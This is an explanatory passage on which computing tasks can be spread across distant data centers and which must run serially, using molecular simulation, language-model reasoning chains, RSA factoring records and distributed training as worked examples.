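With an average wait of one microsecond, the thousand short runs have a 63% chance of catching the change, the same as one long run. But if the molecule must first go through a series of slower changes that take at least 100 nanoseconds, none of the short runs will last long enough to reach it. Researchers can start new runs from the most advanced states that earlier runs reached, but they would need at least 100 rounds, one after another, which would take as long as a single 100-nanosecond run. The extra machines would let researchers explore more paths, but not finish any one path sooner.

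There is a theoretical reason to expect no general shortcut for simulating moving bodies. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) points out that colliding billiard balls can be arranged to carry out any computation, so a method that could always skip ahead in such a simulation could skip ahead in any computation. This argument applies only to exact answers in the hardest cases. Many real simulations may be easier, and an approximate answer calculated in parallel may be good enough for choosing which molecules to test in a laboratory.

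### Reasoning that has to happen in order

Liu and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard puzzle each square may depend on the one solved before it, so extra people wouldn't help.

They formally define a problem as parallel if a reasonable number of processors can solve it in a number of rounds that grows very slowly with the size of the problem. Adding a million numbers qualifies, because processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. They call all other problems inherently serial, and hypothesize that these include answering mathematical questions and making sequences of decisions. The hypothesis depends on an assumption, shared by most computer scientists, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently have no fast parallel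 solution.

Investigating a break-in is often serial in this sense. The investigator uses the account an intruder used on one server to work out which server to examine next, then finds something there that leads to a third. A hundred models could search all the servers at once, but they might not recognize the important clue on the third without having seen the first two.

A language model also writes its reasoning one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 200,000 tokens takes 33 minutes. A defender with a thousand sites can run a thousand chains in that time but cannot split one chain across the sites to finish it in two seconds. If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 1\%$, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. For a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts,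 a thousand attempts give a 0.1% chance. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit of more attempts is usually smaller.

Extra copies help much more if someone can check the intermediate steps. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It gets all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts. If ten copies try each step and a reliable test picks out a correct answer, they almost always solve the problem. The copies can be at different sites because they exchange only a little text after each step, but the 50 steps still have to happen in order.

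To speed up the chain of reasoning itself, the defender needs faster hardware. Liu and colleagues give the example of Cerebras, whose chips are each the size of a silicon wafer and read data from their own memory extremely quickly. A defender could keep its fastest machines for long chains of reasoning and use slower ones to search code or screen logs.

### Factoring, a job with both kinds of stage

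Some jobs combine work that can be spread across data centers with work that can't. One is factoring large numbers, which researchers do to test how safe encryption keys are. An RSA key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can break the key. Each new factoring record helps defenders judge which keys to replace.

The best general method for factoring large numbers is the number field sieve. Its basic idea also works for a small number such as 1,649. Squaring 41 and dividing by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and doing the same with 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product of 41 and 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference, $114 - 80 = 34$, shares the factor 17 with 1,649, which is 17 × 97.

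For a large number, the two main stages are:

1. Sieving, or relation collection, searches for useful numbers like 41 and 43, whose remainders have only small prime factors. Each machine can search its own range.
2. The matrix stage finds a set of them whose product is a square. It uses an enormous table that shows which primes appear in which relation.

In 2020 Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, in *Factorization of RSA-250*, announced that they had factored a number with 250 digits. They give the cost in core-years, the work one processor core does in a year:

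| Stage | Core-years | Share | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sieving | 2,450 | 91% | On scattered machines |
| Matrix | 250 | 9% | On closely connected machines |

Factoring RSA-250 took a few months and used tens of thousands of machines worldwide, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). By Amdahl's law, if the matrix stage still took as long as on a single core, even instant sieving would make the whole job only about 11 times as fast as on that core.

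*Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reports that the table for RSA-250 had about 405 million rows and 100 billion nonzero entries. The matrix stage multiplies this table by a long list of bits, then by the result, and so on, so each multiplication needs the complete result of the previous one. For the slightly smaller RSA-240, groups of eight servers took 1.3 seconds per multiplication and spent about 30% of that time communicating over a fast local network.

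If two distant sites shared one of these chains of multiplications for RSA-250, they would have to swap halves of a 3.2-gigabyte list after each of the about 1.2 million multiplications in the longest part of the chain. By a rough calculation, the swaps would take 36 days in total on a 5 Gbps link but less than two days on a 100 Gbps link, so a good enough connection could make two sites work as one cluster here.

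More recent factoring records were set on GPUs. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), an entry in a database of prime numbers, records that Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher then factored RSA-896 with the help of Claude and idle GPUs. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* attributes the new records to better engineering of the same sieve, not to a mathematical breakthrough. It estimates that a standard 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Pooling every data center in the world would fall far short of the computing power needed.

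### How the RSA-768 team divided the matrix stage

An earlier team managed to split even the matrix stage among distant clusters. Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues (2010), in *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus*, used an algorithm called block Wiedemann, which can replace one long chain of multiplications with several shorter ones that start from different lists. The work had three parts:

1. Clusters in France, Japan and Switzerland ran eight separate chains. Each chain had about 565,000 multiplications on average, and faster clusters took on longer chains.
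2. The team gathered the results at one cluster in Lausanne, Switzerland, which worked out a pattern linking all eight. This took 17 hours and up to a terabyte of memory.
3. The clusters used that pattern to calculate the answer in another round of separate chains, with about 380,000 multiplications each.

The whole matrix stage took 119 days. NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company that supplied one of the clusters, estimated that the work would take 155 years on a single 2.2 GHz processor. Sieving had taken about 1,500 core-years.

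Each chain still needed its own tightly coupled cluster, with about 200 gigabytes of memory. Kleinjung, Nussbaum and Thomé, in *Using a grid platform for solving large sparse linear systems over GF(2)*, list the speed of every cluster. Two of their setups had the same type of processor and the same number of cores but different networks:

| Network inside the cluster | Time per multiplication | Share spent communicating |
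|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand, 20 Gbps | 3.5 seconds | 30% |
| Ethernet, 1 Gbps | 8.4 seconds | 67% |

Splitting the work also required a good deal of organization. Jobs on the shared French clusters often ran only at night and on weekends, and some stopped whenever another user wanted the machines. Every job had to load about 75 gigabytes of prepared data before starting, then save its progress regularly. One wrong bit would have spread through the list and ruined the chain, so the team checked the saved results.

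In return, the team got access to enough machines but gained hardly any speed. The fastest cluster would have finished in about the same time on its own if the researchers could have used it without interruption. A defender who can take over one good cluster is better off doing that. Combining clusters is useful when every suitable one is only partly available.

More clusters would have shortened the work only up to a point. Doubling the number of chains halves the length of each, but it also doubles the memory needed for the middle part and quadruples its running time. If the rest of the work had divided perfectly and the Lausanne cluster had still done the middle part, the work would have taken about 62 days with 16 chains, 41 with 32 and 61 with 64.

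The team also moved work from the matrix stage to the sieving stage by collecting about twice as many relations as it needed, which gave it more choice in building the table. The table it had originally expected would have been about 1.75 times as hard to process. The extra sieving took roughly 750 core-years and saved a little over 100 in the matrix stage. This would be wasteful if all machines were equally useful, but it makes sense for a defender with many scattered machines and few good clusters.

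### What each task needs

The next table compares these tasks with the ones that divide easily. The last column gives the smallest group of machines that can do useful work on its own.

| Task | What the parts exchange | How often | Smallest useful cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching code, writing patches | Code, reports and patches | Once per assignment | One model copy (1 to 40 H100s) |
| Screening logs or AI outputs | Text, scores and alerts | Once per log or conversation | One model copy |
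| Screening candidate drugs | Lists of molecules and scores | Once per list | One processor core |
| Many short molecular simulations | Starting positions and results | At the start and end of each run | One GPU |
| One long molecular simulation | Positions of nearby atoms | Every step, perhaps 2,000 times per second | One server or a few |
| Long chain of reasoning | Partial results inside the model | Several times per layer for every token | One model copy |
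| Sieving for factoring | Search ranges and relations | Once per range | One processor core with 1 to 2 gigabytes of memory |
| Matrix stage of factoring | Parts of a long list of bits | Every multiplication, every few seconds | For RSA-768, about 200 gigabytes of memory per chain and a terabyte for the middle part |
| Ordinary pretraining | Gradients | Every step, every few seconds | For a run like Grok 4's, 96,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days |

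### An illustrative calculation with ten sites

Imagine a defender with one site of 400,000 H100-equivalents and nine sites of 100,000, joined by ordinary long-distance links. The numbers are invented to show how the usable total depends on the task:

| Type of work | Usable H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Independent tasks | 1.3 million |
| One tightly coupled job | 400,000 |
| Low-communication training | 870,000 to 1.3 million |

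The last row divides the total by an efficiency penalty of 1.0 to 1.5, a range that comes from experiments with at most eight learners and much smaller models. On these figures, pooling the sites gives the defender 2.2 to 3.25 times as much training computation as the largest site alone. Frontier training runs grow fivefold each year, so this gain equals six to nine months of growth.

To get this result, the software has to give the largest site four times as much work as each of the others. If all ten sites received equal shares and waited for one another, the largest would be idle three quarters of the time, and the total before the penalty would be 1 million.

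The links also have to be fast enough. Take a model with a trillion parameters, 5-second steps and an exchange every 100 steps, with 4 bits per parameter. In a ring of ten sites, each site has to send 1.8 times the size of the update, or 7.2 trillion bits. The table shows what happens if the sites stop calculating during the exchange:

| Link speed per site | Length of exchange | Time spent calculating | Usable H100-equivalents |
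|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 2 hours | 6% | 56,000 to 84,000 |
| 5 Gbps | 24 minutes | 26% | 220,000 to 340,000 |
| 25 Gbps | 4.8 minutes | 63% | 550,000 to 830,000 |
| 100 Gbps | 1.2 minutes | 87% | 760,000 to 1.1 million |

At 5 Gbps, the ten sites together do less than the largest site could do alone. If they keep calculating during the exchange, they can reach the full 870,000 to 1.3 million, but each exchange must then finish within 500 seconds, which takes at least 14.4 Gbps. Sites with slower links could exchange less often, which at 5 Gbps would mean every 288 steps. The first DiLoCo experiments used even longer intervals, but only with small models and about eight learners, so the penalty for a run like this one might be higher than 1.5.

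A deadline can rule out pooling even when the links are fast enough. Suppose the defender needs 14 days to connect the sites, copy the data and test the software. If the largest site starts immediately and works alone, it provides 12 million accelerator-days in a month, somewhat more than Grok 4's training needed. If all ten sites start together after the 14 days, they provide 14 to 21 million in the same month. For deadlines shorter than 20 to 26 days, waiting for the other sites would give the defender less computation than using the largest site alone.

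The defender could avoid this loss by starting at the largest site and adding the others when they are ready, as Google did on a small scale with Decoupled DiLoCo. This would provide 19 to 26 million accelerator-days in a month. New optical equipment usually takes a year or more to arrive, so if the sites needed it first, they would contribute nothing to that month's training run. All nine could still search code from the first day.
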